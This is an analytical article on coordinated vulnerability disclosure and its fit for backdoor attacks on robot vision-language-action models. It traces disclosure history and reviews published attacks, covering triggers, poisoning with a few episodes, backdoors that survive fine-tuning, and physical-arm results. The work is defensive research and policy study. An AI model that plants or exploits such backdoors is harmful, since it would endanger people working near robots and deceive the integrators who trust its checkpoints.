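# Coordinated vulnerability disclosure and the publication of backdoor attacks on robot foundation models

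## What a robot backdoor is and what disclosure means

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the software industry's usual way of handling security flaws. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows some time for a repair, and then publishes. The practice developed for ordinary programs, which can often be repaired by changing some lines of code. Since 2025 researchers have been publishing flaws in the trained models that control some robots. Someone who tampers with a model's training can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen signal appears. Removing it may require training the model again, and in the meantime a misbehaving robot can hurt somebody.

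### From training data to a working robot

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in camera images and a written or spoken instruction, and outputs robot movements. Most models that control arms also read the robot's own state, such as its joint angles and gripper opening. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, writes the model as a policy π(Aₜ | oₜ), where oₜ is everything the robot observes at moment t (images, instruction, own state) and Aₜ is a short sequence of future movements, which the robot carries out before it needs the next sequence.

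*Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), an earlier review, does not count a system as a vision-language-action (VLA) model if its vision-language model only selects from a set of ready-made skills. This distinction matters for security because a fixed set of skills limits what a tampered model could make a robot arm do. A VLA model produces the movements itself, so the only limits are those imposed by the rest of the robot.

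Developers build a robot foundation model by starting with a vision-language model, which has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures, and training it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses "pretraining" only for the stage that produces the first version able to act. One group usually does this expensive stage, using data from many contributors. According to Kadam and Parsa, the Open X-Embodiment dataset, which many academic groups use, pools more than a million recorded trajectories from 22 kinds of robot and 21 institutions. OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, learned from 970,000 episodes in that dataset. The much smaller SmolVLA learned from 22,900 episodes in 481 datasets contributed by its user community.

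The group then publishes a checkpoint, a saved file of the model's trained weights that others can download and run. The accompanying documentation varies. NVIDIA described the first of its GR00T humanoid models in a paper and the next three only in release notes, and Kadam and Parsa remark that nobody can check the data and evaluations behind those later versions to the standard of a published work.

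A second group downloads the checkpoint and fine-tunes it, which means training it further for a particular robot or task. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) explains that the movements have to fit the joint limits and geometry of the hardware, or the robot can't execute them safely. Several of the works that Kadam and Parsa survey used only about 50 demonstrations to adapt a model to a new task. One efficient technique, low-rank adaptation, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones frozen, so nearly everything the first group released is still there afterwards.

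The last party is the integrator, a company that builds someone else's model into a robot or a workplace. The robot might not hold a copy of the model. In Kadam and Parsa's comparison, every model whose developers name the hardware runs on a desktop or data-centre graphics processor or on cloud chips, in some cases over a network.

Many robots don't use openly shared models. Most industrial developers train mainly on their own data, and some never release their weights. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, announced in October 2026, controls robot arms by writing and running control code, so it isn't a VLA model in this sense. But when a model is shared openly, its file passes between strangers, and at each handover someone could tamper with it or a warning could get lost.

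### Backdoors, bugs and adversarial inputs

A backdoor attack makes a model behave as the attacker chooses when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. This definition comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For a robot, the trigger could be a word in the instruction or an object in view. The attacker needs to control part of the training data or the model itself. The trigger also has to be rare in normal operation, or the robot would misbehave in everyday use and someone would investigate.

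*BadVLA* (2025), the first published backdoor attack on VLA models, reported results for OpenVLA in simulated tasks. The backdoored model's success rates were within five percentage points of the clean model's when the trigger was absent, but the robot failed nearly every task when it was present. An integrator who ran the usual benchmarks on that checkpoint would have had no reason to reject it.

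An ordinary software bug is a mistake in code that a careful reader can locate. Existing practice copes well with such bugs even in machine-learning software, for instance a memory error in a library used to train models. A backdoor's planted behaviour sits in the model's weights, millions or billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, so the robot's code can be flawless and reading it won't reveal the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues accept that conventional scanning of model files catches some supply-chain problems, but they think a poisoned model calls for new detection methods. They also cite experiments in which backdoors survived fine-tuning by later users. The second group on the route therefore can't assume that its own training has removed whatever the first group, or someone upstream of it, put in.

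People easily confuse backdoors with adversarial inputs. An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered to make a model err, such as a stop sign with a sticker that causes a car's vision system to misread it. This requires no tampering with training. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) distinguish attackers who can influence only the inputs to a finished model from those who can also influence its training data. Some of them worked at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a neutral body that passes reports of flaws between the people who find them and the companies that must fix them. CERT/CC has also published a note warning that classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method, are vulnerable to arbitrary misclassification. An attacker using adversarial inputs has to find weaknesses in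 a model that nobody has tampered with, whereas an attacker using a backdoor already knows the weakness because they put it there.

A backdoor and an accidental flaw can look the same from the outside. If a robot arm swerves whenever a certain object comes into view, a technician can't readily tell whether somebody planted the response or the model learned it by accident from its training data. Anyone who finds a suspicious model faces the same uncertainty when deciding whom to tell.

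### Whether a backdoor counts as a vulnerability

The disclosure rules apply to vulnerabilities, so it matters whether a backdoor is one. The *Vulnerability* page of CERT/CC's disclosure guide defines the term as conditions or behaviour that make it possible to break a security policy, whether somebody has stated that policy or it is only implicit.

A backdoored model in a working robot fits CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability fairly easily, because the hidden response is a behaviour that violates an implicit security policy. Hardly any warehouse has a written rule against strangers taking over a robot arm by holding up a particular object, but every warehouse has that policy implicitly. CERT/CC lists software defects, configuration or design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems, and changes in the environment as possible causes of vulnerabilities. Sabotage isn't on the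 list, but the page doesn't say the list is complete. The same page also describes a vulnerability more loosely as an undesirable, exploitable and "likely unintended" feature that lets an attacker do something they otherwise couldn't. A planted backdoor is intended by the person who planted it, but not by the robot's vendor or owner. That passage includes bodily injury among the possible effects, so the potential for physical harm doesn't exclude robots.

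Whether a planted backdoor should be reported to the model's developer like an ordinary flaw depends largely on who planted it. If the person who uploaded the model did, the backdoor is arguably closer to malware, and the natural response is to take the model down, as a software repository would a malicious package, rather than give the uploader 90 days to fix it. But an honest developer who pretrained on data that somebody else had poisoned is a vendor with a defective product, and needs the report as much as any other vendor would.

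A finding that concerns no particular product is harder to classify as a vulnerability. The abstract of a disclosure standard for vendors, reproduced on the European standards site StandICT.eu, defines a vulnerability almost as CERT/CC does but adds that the behaviour is present in a system, product, component or service. A checkpoint is a component, but a new technique for planting backdoors is not, and the only models backdoored with it may be on the researchers' own machines.

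Spring and colleagues found a version of this gap when they imagined giving public catalogue numbers to flaws in machine learning. They found that a trained model is "fairly clearly a product", but that flaws in learning algorithms fit existing practice less well, partly because that practice assumes somebody is responsible for the fix. They also hold that a vulnerability depends on where the system operates. Buildings, for example, had no aircraft-related vulnerabilities before there were aircraft. By that reasoning, the same backdoored checkpoint is a different problem in a simulator than in a machine that works next to people. This is sensible, but it means nobody can judge how serious a poisoned file is without knowing who has downloaded it and for what.

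### The terms of disclosure

CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes coordinated disclosure as the process of collecting information from the people who find flaws, sharing it among those with a stake in them, and telling the public that the flaws exist and what can be done about them. In practice, the finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, and publication follows after an agreed or fixed time. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* gives the purpose as "reducing adversary advantage" while the flaw is being fixed.

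The guide gives each participant a role. The finder discovers the flaw, and the reporter, often the same person, passes on the information. The vendor made or maintains the product, the deployer has to install the fix, and a coordinator may help them work together. An integrator that puts a pretrained model into a robot can be both a deployer of someone else's checkpoint and a vendor to its own customers.

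Many people still say "responsible disclosure". An older CERT/CC page, *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, used that term when the reporter sets a timetable and expects the vendor to adapt. In coordinated disclosure, the two negotiate. CERT/CC now avoids the word "responsible" because vendors use it for finders who wait for a patch, while finders use it for vendors who act quickly.

Full disclosure means publishing everything about a flaw at once, whether or not a fix exists and sometimes without notifying the vendor. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* explains that supporters of full disclosure believe it lets customers protect themselves and press the vendor to act, and lets other researchers reproduce the finding. The same page describes a middle course, limited disclosure, which tells users enough to take precautions but withholds technical details while someone prepares a fix.

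An embargo is the period between the private report and publication. Under CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles*, participants informally agree on a definite end date, a few days to a few months away. The agreement isn't a contract, and any participant may leave it at any time.

A proof of concept is code or a demonstration showing that a flaw can be exploited. For a program, it's typically a short script. For a robot backdoor, it could be the attack code, a poisoned checkpoint or only a video of a robot arm malfunctioning. These differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker.

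### Three cases

Findings about robot backdoors come in at least three situations, and the rules of disclosure bear on each of them differently.

In the method case, researchers demonstrate a new attack in a laboratory and publish the technique. They plant the backdoor in their own copy of an open model and choose the trigger themselves, as in *BadVLA*. Nobody's robot is compromised, and the developer of the open model has published nothing defective, so it's not clear what the developer could repair in response to a private report.

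In the poisoned-file case, someone finds a backdoor in a public checkpoint or dataset. The finder can report that specific file to whoever hosts it. But people whom neither the host nor the author can identify may already have copies, and some may have fine-tuned the model and shared it under another name.

In the fielded case, the backdoor is found in robots already in use, so there are customers to warn and bystanders who can be hurt. The company that trained the model, the one that adapted it and the one that installed it may each have part of the fix.

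In the poisoned-file and fielded cases, unlike with most ordinary bugs, someone may have planted the backdoor and would already know the trigger. The finder and others trying to help may not know it, because they can establish that a model contains something suspicious without learning what sets it off.

An embargo helps with an ordinary bug because attackers may not have found it yet, but whoever planted a backdoor already knows about it, and secrecy leaves the robot's owner using the machine without a warning. Secrecy can still do some good. A trigger may be as simple as a spoken word, and once it is public, anyone within earshot of the robot could try it. A public warning could also prompt the planter to use the backdoor before it is removed. So it may make sense to treat the existence of a backdoor and the identity of its trigger as separate secrets, which protect different people and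 might be published on different dates. Software practice offers a partial precedent, since CERT/CC advises speeding up disclosure when there is evidence that attackers are already exploiting a flaw. The precedent is only partial because an attacker may hold the trigger without having used it.

If disclosure rules are meant to reduce the attacker's advantage while someone fixes the problem, each rule can be judged by whether it still does so when the finding is an attack method, a poisoned file, or a robot already in use.

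## How software security arrived at coordinated disclosure

The rules for disclosing software flaws developed over about thirty years, mostly in response to complaints. People who found flaws complained that vendors didn't act on their reports, while vendors complained that publishing the flaws helped criminals exploit them. A rule may have no purpose where the complaint that led to it doesn't arise.

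### Private reports and the reaction against them

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, spread across the early internet. That same month, Carnegie Mellon University created CERT/CC at the direction of DARPA, the US defence research agency. CERT/CC dealt with vendors privately, and until 2000 it did not publish flaws that vendors had left unfixed (Luening, 2000, *Security group issues ultimatum for bug patches*).

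Under this arrangement, if a vendor did nothing, the flaw stayed open and the people running the affected machines didn't know about it. Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list on 5 November 1993, partly out of dissatisfaction with CERT/CC. Anyone could post a flaw there, whether or not the vendor had responded. The list had 2,500 subscribers by May 1995 and more than 40,000 by February 2000. Elias Levy, who moderated it from 1996 to 2001, later recalled that vendors in the early days weren't making patches, so subscribers discussed how to fix the software themselves. Full disclosure therefore began partly as a way for users to help themselves, not only to embarrass companies.

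Its supporters expected vendors to write more patches once customers knew to ask for them. They also pointed out that two people can discover the same flaw independently, so an attacker may already be using a flaw that its finder keeps secret. Secrecy then withholds the information only from the people who need to defend themselves.

### Notice periods and the first deadline

Vendors replied that finders were publishing without giving them a chance to respond. By 2000 some were citing an "unwritten" standard for how many days' notice a finder should give. This prompted a hacker, rain forest puppy (2000), to write a standard down as *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* and post it to Bugtraq on 12 June. The policy bound only its author, though others were welcome to use it. An online history kept at the University of Fribourg describes it as the first known attempt to formalise how a finder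 should deal with a vendor. The policy aimed for a joint announcement that included a patch, but the finder alone decided whether to publish exploit tools as well. Version 2.0 followed on 17 October. *RFPolicy v2.0* (rain forest puppy, 2000) summed up the changes as "Less stringent on timeframes, more stringent on communication." Four months of feedback had apparently made the exact number of days seem less important than whether the vendor replied to the finder.

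On 3 October 2000, CERT/CC announced a change of policy in a message to Bugtraq, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000). From 9 October, it would publish every reported flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed. It could change the date if attackers were already exploiting the flaw, if the threat was especially serious or trivial, or if a repair meant changing an established standard. It would tell vendors its plans beforehand and would not publish exploit code. Cory Cohen, a member of the CERT/CC team, described the policy to Luening as a "middle-of-the-road decision", and Levy called it a step in the right direction.

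CERT/CC still has the 45-day rule, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives the reasons for it. Large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet, so a shorter period wouldn't produce patches any sooner. Keeping quiet until a fix exists doesn't work either, because finders who see no prospect of publication often feel they have to go public on their own to make the vendor act. The deadline was therefore aimed at finders as much as vendors, since it gave vendors some time and gave finders who kept quiet a date for publication.

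### The argument over detail

A series of worms in 2001 revived the dispute. Culp (2001), who ran Microsoft's security response centre, made the vendors' case in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. Culp blamed the security community for supplying the "blueprints" behind Code Red, Nimda and three other worms that had caused billions of dollars of damage. Culp objected to "step-by-step instructions for exploiting security vulnerabilities" (quoted in the University of Fribourg history), and observed that every one of these worms used a flaw for which such instructions had been widely published.

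The vendors argue that publishing a flaw's technical details before a patch exists helps attackers rather than users, even if the finder means well. Most users can do nothing with the details, but attackers with little skill can use them to carry out attacks they otherwise couldn't.

The security writer Bruce Schneier replied the following month in *Full Disclosure* (2001), accusing Microsoft of leading a campaign to restrict information about security flaws. He argued that publicity makes vendors act, and in 2007 he put it more strongly, calling public scrutiny "the only reliable way to improve security".

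Culp and Schneier were partly arguing about different things. Culp objected to publishing instructions for exploiting flaws, but a finder can tell the public that a flaw exists, and press the vendor to fix it, without giving such instructions. CERT/CC was already doing this when it published flaws but withheld exploits. Full disclosure also lets others check the claim and test whether a patch works.

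Code Red is an awkward example for both Schneier and Culp. *Don't Be Quick to Accuse Code Red-Stricken Colleagues of Negligence* (Bekker, 2001) reports that in mid-June 2001, before the worm spread, Microsoft emailed more than 250,000 subscribers to its security list and urged them to install a patch. Microsoft also claimed to have sent representatives to many of its largest customers. The vendor had acted, as Schneier wanted publicity to make vendors do, but the worm still infected many machines whose owners hadn't installed the patch. Culp can fairly reply that published details remain dangerous after a patch comes out. But waiting for the vendor would not have prevented Code Red, and Culp's list of worms doesn't show how many of them attackers would have written without the published instructions, since attackers can also learn about a flaw by studying the patch.

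### From "responsible" to "coordinated"

By 2010 most people who found software flaws reported them privately to the vendor, according to *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure*, which Google's security team published on 20 July that year. How long a vendor could take to fix a flaw was still unsettled. Tavis Ormandy, a Google researcher, had recently published a flaw in Microsoft's software. He said publication let others work on the problem, while Microsoft said it helped criminals spread malware faster. Some researchers who sided with Ormandy formed a "Microsoft-Spurned Researcher Collective", which shared its initials with Microsoft's response centre, and promised to disclose every flaw they found.

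Google's team objected to the term "responsible disclosure" because it implied that any other approach was irresponsible. They argued that leaving a flaw open for a long time can also be irresponsible. Dark Reading's *Google Seeks Redefinition Of 'Responsible Disclosure'* reported that they suggested a limit of 60 days for critical bugs in widely used software.

Microsoft dropped the word two days later. Thomlinson (2010), in *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, presented the new term as a way out of an endless debate. Little changed in substance, and Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft Revises Policy on Reporting Security Flaws* (2010) quoted Thomlinson conceding that it was not "a huge departure". The main difference was that Microsoft now accepted that a finder might publish before a fix if attackers were already using the flaw, provided the announcement focused on workarounds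 and the finder coordinated it with the vendor as closely as possible.

Organizations differ on whether the new name means that the vendor sets the disclosure date. Google's Project Zero, a vulnerability-hunting team formed later, uses "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" for an arrangement in which the vendor always sets that date. CERT/CC uses the term more broadly, and its own practice has included a deadline since 2000.

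### Project Zero's 90 days

Google launched Project Zero on 15 July 2014. In *Announcing Project Zero* (Evans, 2014), the company promised to report bugs only to the software's vendor and to log each one in a database that the public could later use to check how long the repair took. The team set a disclosure deadline of 90 days. Other organisations already had deadlines, and Google (2015) called 90 days a middle-of-the-road choice, citing CERT/CC's 45 days, Yahoo's 90 and the 120 of ZDI, another disclosure programme. Project Zero's contribution was to apply one deadline to everybody, including Google, with very few exceptions.

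Project Zero (2019) attributes the choice to its researchers' earlier experience of letting vendors set the timing for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The team also repeatedly found flaws that attackers already had, which it calls bug collisions. Nobody can measure how often this happens, since attackers don't report their finds, but if it's common, each month of delay harms users.

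Vendors soon found a problem with the rule. Microsoft releases patches once a month, so the deadline could pass when a fix was ready, or nearly ready, but not yet released. From February 2015, Google gave vendors 14 extra days if they committed to releasing a fix within that time. Grooten (2015), in *Google relaxes disclosure policy following criticism*, thought this response reasonable.

Until 2020, Project Zero could publish a flaw as soon as the vendor released a fix. A vendor that worked quickly lost the rest of its 90 days of secrecy, and the flaw might become public before its customers had updated. Code Red had involved the same problem, because a patch existed but many people hadn't installed it. Willis (2020) announced a one-year trial in which Project Zero would wait the full 90 days regardless of when the fix came. A vendor that finished on day 20 would then have 70 days to get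 the patch onto people's machines.

The trial gave vendors a reason to hurry, but Willis (2021) reported no significant shift in how fast they developed patches. Vendors also still worried about details coming out before most users had updated. In April 2021 Project Zero therefore separated the time for developing a patch from the time for installing it. Under the "90+30" rule, a vendor had 90 days to produce a fix. If it met the deadline, Project Zero withheld the technical details for another 30 days while users installed the fix. If it missed the deadline, Project Zero published the details immediately. For flaws that attackers were already exploiting, the vendor had seven days instead of 90. Willis admitted that the extra month also kept the details from defenders, who use them to judge their risk and to write software that detects attacks. The 90+30 rule lasted until November 2026, when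 *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaced it with a plan for progressively shorter deadlines.

### Whether deadlines made vendors faster

Project Zero's public records are a good place to test Schneier's claim that the prospect of publicity makes vendors act. Schoen (2022) analysed 376 flaws that the team reported from 2019 to 2021 under the standard deadline. Vendors had fixed 351 of them and declined to fix 14, and 11 were still open. The detailed breakdown covers 346 fixed bugs, and these are some of the vendors in it:

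| Vendor | Bugs fixed | Fixed by day 90 | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 84 | 87% | 69 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 76% | 83 |
| Google | 56 | 95% | 44 |
| Linux | 25 | 96% | 25 |
| Oracle | 7 | 43% | 109 |
| All vendors | 346 | 84% | 61 |

Another 10% of the fixes arrived in the grace period and 5% after it. The proportions were similar over a longer period. Between February 2015 and July 2025, by Project Zero's count, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 reported flaws within 90 days and 238 more within the grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60 with no patch available.

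These numbers show that large software companies can usually fix a flaw in about two months, but they are weaker evidence that the deadline is the reason. The comparison with the years before 2014 relies on the researchers' recollection that many fixes took more than six months, and there was no control group of similar bugs reported without a deadline. Project Zero does mention two unnamed vendors that improved. One responded 40% faster to bugs in the same product over seven years, and the other began issuing security updates twice as regularly.

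Some early figures also make the policy look more effective than it was. In mid-February 2015, Google reported that vendors had fixed 95% of a recent batch of bugs within 90 days. The batch consisted of 73 bugs that the team had filed, and vendors had fixed, since 1 October 2014. A bug filed after mid-November could be included only if the vendor had fixed it in less than 90 days, so the batch left out most of the slow repairs. Of all 154 bugs fixed by then, 85% were fixed within 90 days.

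The trend in Schoen's data is also hard to interpret. The average repair time fell from 67 days in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. The largest drop came in the year of the trial that, according to Willis, made no significant difference to patch development. A change in the mix of bugs may account for much of that drop. Apple and Microsoft, both slower than average, received 107 of the 199 reports counted for 2019 but only 31 of the 87 for 2020, and Microsoft's own average rose slightly. Schoen warns that the samples are small and that individual researchers' choice of targets can move the averages.

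Schoen also suspects that vendors treat Project Zero's reports differently because the team is a trusted source and will certainly publish. That would support Schneier's argument. But Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritise its reports over those without a deadline, so part of the gain may come from delaying fixes for bugs that others reported. The deadline probably speeds up the repairs it applies to, but how much it improves security overall is less clear.

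The vendors' side of the argument can be checked against the records by looking for harm from the 95 flaws that Project Zero published unfixed between its founding and July 2025. The team maintains that these releases made no real difference to attackers. It argues that a typical report covers one link in the chain of flaws an attacker would need, and that someone able to build the rest could usually have found a substitute. It also reports no substantial difference between how often attackers reused flaws published before a patch and those published after one, though it gives no numbers. The argument is plausible for the kind of bug Project Zero finds, but it hardly applies to a flaw that works by itself, and the team concedes that opportunistic attackers prefer flaws that need little extra work.

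### One ordinary case

Suppose a Project Zero researcher finds a memory error in the Chrome browser while the 90+30 rule is in force. This example is hypothetical, but its timings are the averages Schoen calculated for 40 Chrome bugs, and its stages come from *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017).

On day 0, after confirming that the error is exploitable, the researcher sends the browser's security team a detailed technical description. The report includes the sentence "This bug is subject to a 90 day disclosure deadline." Chrome and Project Zero are both part of Google, but Project Zero follows the same procedure as an outsider would. A finder who couldn't get an answer from a vendor might turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which generally aims to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, but allows some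 negotiation.

The security team then reproduces the flaw and decides how urgent it is. Vendors have reason to be careful, because people who report flaws sometimes misjudge how serious they are. If the team decided not to fix the flaw, Project Zero would publish the report along with its own assessment of that decision.

By day 5, Chrome's developers have corrected the faulty code and put the correction in the browser's public source code, where anyone can read it. Project Zero considers this roughly equivalent to publishing the flaw, since a skilled attacker can work backwards from the change to the error. Firefox's developers delay adding security fixes to their public code for this reason. Chrome users wait another 25 days before they can get the corrected version.

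The vendor releases the update on day 30 with an advisory that gives the flaw a CVE identifier, names the version that contains the fix and normally credits the finder. Most users never read the advisory, but their browser downloads the update and they get the fix when they next restart it. Around day 60, Project Zero makes its full report public so that other researchers can study the error and look for similar ones.

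WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari browser, took much longer in the same period. Its developers needed an average of 12 days to put a fix in the public code and another 61 to ship it. This met the deadline but gave attackers two months to study each fix before users received it. If a vendor had no fix at day 90 and none due within the grace period, Project Zero would publish the flaw anyway. Users could still take precautions, such as switching browsers. CERT/CC caused some controversy in 2004 when it advised users to do this because of a flaw in the most popular browser at the time.

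### Six conditions for the bargain

In the Chrome case, the vendor has time to fix the flaw, the finder gets to publish, and users receive the fix before most attackers know what the flaw was. This works only if six conditions hold.

1. Somebody identifiable can fix the flaw and accepts the job. Project Zero sends each report to the company or project responsible for the fix. Householder and colleagues list the lack of any vendor contact among the common ways in which disclosure goes wrong.

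2. A fix takes weeks. The deadlines of 45 to 120 days assume that developers can find the error, correct it and test the result in that time. When the repair goes deeper, even strict organisations give way. CERT/CC allows longer for changes to standards or to the core of an operating system, and Project Zero waited 216 days over Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors.

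3. Delivering the fix costs little. A browser updates itself, but Householder and colleagues point out that a networked device on a remote pipeline may need a person to travel to it. For some small devices, the only repair is to replace them. The 30 days in Project Zero's rule would mean nothing to the owners of such equipment.

4. The secret can last as long as the repair. It can end early if somebody leaks the report or finds the same error independently, and with open-source software the correction itself may give it away.

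5. The finder can hold back detail without leaving users helpless. Someone who updates a browser needs the version number and doesn't need to know which line of code was wrong. An attacker needs the opposite. This is why CERT/CC could warn the public from 2000 onwards and still keep exploits to itself.

6. The harm is mostly reversible. Every deadline policy accepts that some flaws will become public before a fix exists, and that some users will suffer for it so that vendors repair the rest faster. That trade is easier to defend when the usual result is a computer that its owner can wipe and restore. It was never entirely true of software, since nobody can take back stolen data, and it is much less true of cars and medical devices.

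The second and fourth conditions depend on each other. Users can tolerate a slow repair if the flaw stays secret, or a leak if the fix is days away, but they can hardly tolerate a slow repair after a leak.

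## What has been published on backdoors in robot models

The published research on backdoors in VLA models dates from May 2025, and almost all of it belongs to the method case. Researchers often report attack success rates above 90%. How worrying those rates are depends on what counts as a success, whether the robot was real, and how much access the researchers assumed the attacker had.

### Attacks in simulation

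Most testing takes place in LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks in which a robot arm follows an instruction such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. Researchers usually use four of its suites, each with ten tasks.

*BadVLA* used four versions of OpenVLA, one for each suite, and reported average attack success rates of 96% to 98%, depending on the trigger. The attack also worked on SpatialVLA, another open model, in a different simulator. On three tasks there, an untampered SpatialVLA succeeded 70% to 80% of the time, while the backdoored copy succeeded 70% of the time without the trigger and never with it.

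The attack success rates come from a formula that compares the backdoored model with an untampered one:

attack success = (1 − T/T₀) × (N/N₀)

T is the share of tasks the backdoored model completes when the trigger is present, and N is the share it completes without it. T₀ and N₀ are the same figures for the untampered model. The first factor rises as the trigger does more damage, and the second reduces the score if the backdoor also lowers performance without the trigger. The score can't exceed 100%.

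This formula measures only lost performance, not what the robot did instead. In *BadVLA* the arm started normally, drifted off course and failed to grasp the object. The researchers didn't try to make it perform any particular action, and they left it to later work to study how severe the harm could be.

The experiments also seem to have been small. The main success rates for OpenVLA are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests about 60 trials per suite. The rates for SpatialVLA are all multiples of 10%, which is consistent with as few as ten trials per task. A fall from 70% to zero is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the finding that normal performance barely suffers is less precise than the decimals suggest.

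Other researchers have since reproduced the *BadVLA* attack. In *AttackVLA* (November 2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues ran a range of existing attacks on OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and Physical Intelligence's π₀-fast. *BadVLA* scored close to 100% on all three models. However, they counted every failed task as a success for the attack, without comparing the failure rate with that of an untampered model. On the suite of longer tasks, the SpatialVLA models they backdoored with their own method completed only 14% to 23% of tasks with no trigger present, so such a model would score about 80% by this measure even without a trigger. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for better ways of scoring.

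Their own attack counts as successful only if the robot carries out a whole sequence of movements chosen by the attacker, which is evidently much harder to achieve than making the robot fail. On average, it succeeded 75% of the time on OpenVLA, 52% on SpatialVLA and 48% on π₀-fast. Without the trigger, the same models completed 88%, 61% and 76% of their normal tasks. The attack's success rates varied widely. On OpenVLA it worked every time in one suite of tasks but only 19% of the time in the suite of longer tasks, for which the researchers had few demonstrations.

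In 2026, *State Backdoor* reported high success on five VLA models and five tasks, with normal behaviour intact. *FlowHijack*, presented by An, Luo and colleagues at the computer-vision conference CVPR that year, targeted models such as π₀ that generate smooth, continuous movements, because attacks designed for the older type of model didn't transfer directly. The NeurIPS conference had already accepted *BadVLA* for its main programme in 2025, so backdoor attacks on robot models are now an ordinary subject at the large machine-learning conferences.

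### Attacks on physical robots

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, planted backdoors in three models, then fine-tuned them on clean data as a user might. In simulation, the attacks still succeeded on average 95% of the time for OpenVLA, 92% for SpatialVLA and 86% for π₀.₅, a later relative of π₀. On normal LIBERO tasks, the backdoored OpenVLA scored 95%, compared with 96% for an untampered copy. Fewer published tests use real arms, and untampered models often perform badly in those tests.

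They then put a version of OpenVLA on a Franka arm, a common laboratory robot, and gave it three tabletop tasks. They reported an average attack success rate of 79.8%, using the same formula as *BadVLA*. One task was to knock an object over:

| Model | Success without trigger | Success with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Untampered | 46% | 45% |
| Backdoored | 44% | 8% |

The formula gives (1 − 8/45) × (44/46), or 78.6%. Over all three tasks, the untampered model succeeded 29% of the time, the backdoored model 28%, and the backdoored model with the trigger about 5%. The trigger clearly had an effect, but the robot failed about 70% of the time even without an attack, and a company seems unlikely to install one like it.

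Li and colleagues ran their physical tests on π₀-fast, also with a Franka arm. Their targeted attack worked in 50% of trials, about as often as in simulation, and the robot completed 60% of its normal tasks. They tried only two target actions, both of which involved placing a piece of fried chicken. TabVLA, an earlier attack that makes the gripper open, worked more than 90% of the time on the same model in simulation but only 20% of the time on the arm. High scores in simulation are therefore a poor guide to results on a real robot.

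The most severe outcome they illustrate, an arm losing control and crashing into a bin, came from an adversarial input, not a backdoor.

Bühler and Schutera (2026) worked entirely on a physical robot, the inexpensive SO-101 arm, in *!Imperio, smolVLA*. They fine-tuned SmolVLA to pick up a toy brick and put it on a marked square, which the arm did within the 30-second limit about half the time. When the training data included three poisoned episodes alongside 320 clean ones, the arm locked into one position and failed in every trial with the trigger. Without the trigger, it still succeeded about 50% of the time.

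They also report that a single poisoned episode reduced success with the trigger to 6.7%. But an unpoisoned model given the same trigger succeeded only 27.8% of the time, because the unfamiliar input alone confused it. The episode's effect is therefore the drop from 27.8% to 6.7%, and measuring from 50% exaggerates it.

A locked arm is more often a nuisance than a danger, since many machines stop on purpose when they detect a fault, but it would be dangerous if the arm were holding something heavy over somebody. The success rates in these physical tests of VLA models measure whether the robot did its task and, in Li and colleagues' targeted attack, whether it did the attacker's task instead. They leave out how hard the arm moved, how close it came to a person and whether a separate safety system would have stopped it.

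### What the attacker needs

An attacker needs access twice, once to plant the backdoor and once to present the trigger. The published attacks differ mainly in the first.

*BadVLA* assumes that the attacker has a full copy of the model and controls its training, as a company that trains models for paying customers would. The attacker can't change the model's architecture or interfere with the robot after delivery. This assumption is plausible for a customer who outsources all the training, but many users do the last stage themselves.

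Zhou and colleagues criticise *BadVLA* on this point. They assume an attacker who controls the pretrained model before distribution but has no influence afterwards, which is close to the poisoned-file case. *BadVLA* had reported that attack success stayed high after further training. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA models carrying the *BadVLA* backdoor on clean data, it fell to 32%.

Other attackers need only alter the training data, without running the training themselves. Li and colleagues tampered with 4% of the training demonstrations, and Bühler and Schutera with about 1%. Comparison experiments in *BadVLA* had made data poisoning look unpromising, because the simpler poisoning methods tried there left the models unable to do any task, with or without the trigger. Anyone who used such a model would have noticed at once. A year later, Bühler and Schutera, one of them an independent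 researcher, obtained a working backdoor with consumer-grade hardware and a few altered recordings.

An attacker who contributes data still has to get it into someone's training set, but the researchers in these experiments didn't have to get theirs past a reviewer. Bühler and Schutera poisoned a dataset they had recorded themselves. They describe platforms that accept community contributions as trusting, but they don't report testing whether one would accept the altered recordings.

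The second kind of access, which gets less attention, is the ability to put the right object in front of the camera or the right words in the instruction. In a locked factory that may take an insider, but in a shop or a home almost any visitor could do it. *BadVLA* warns that an everyday object could act as a trigger, so a robot might also misbehave without an attacker present, because of something a bystander happened to put down.

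### Language models that write robot plans

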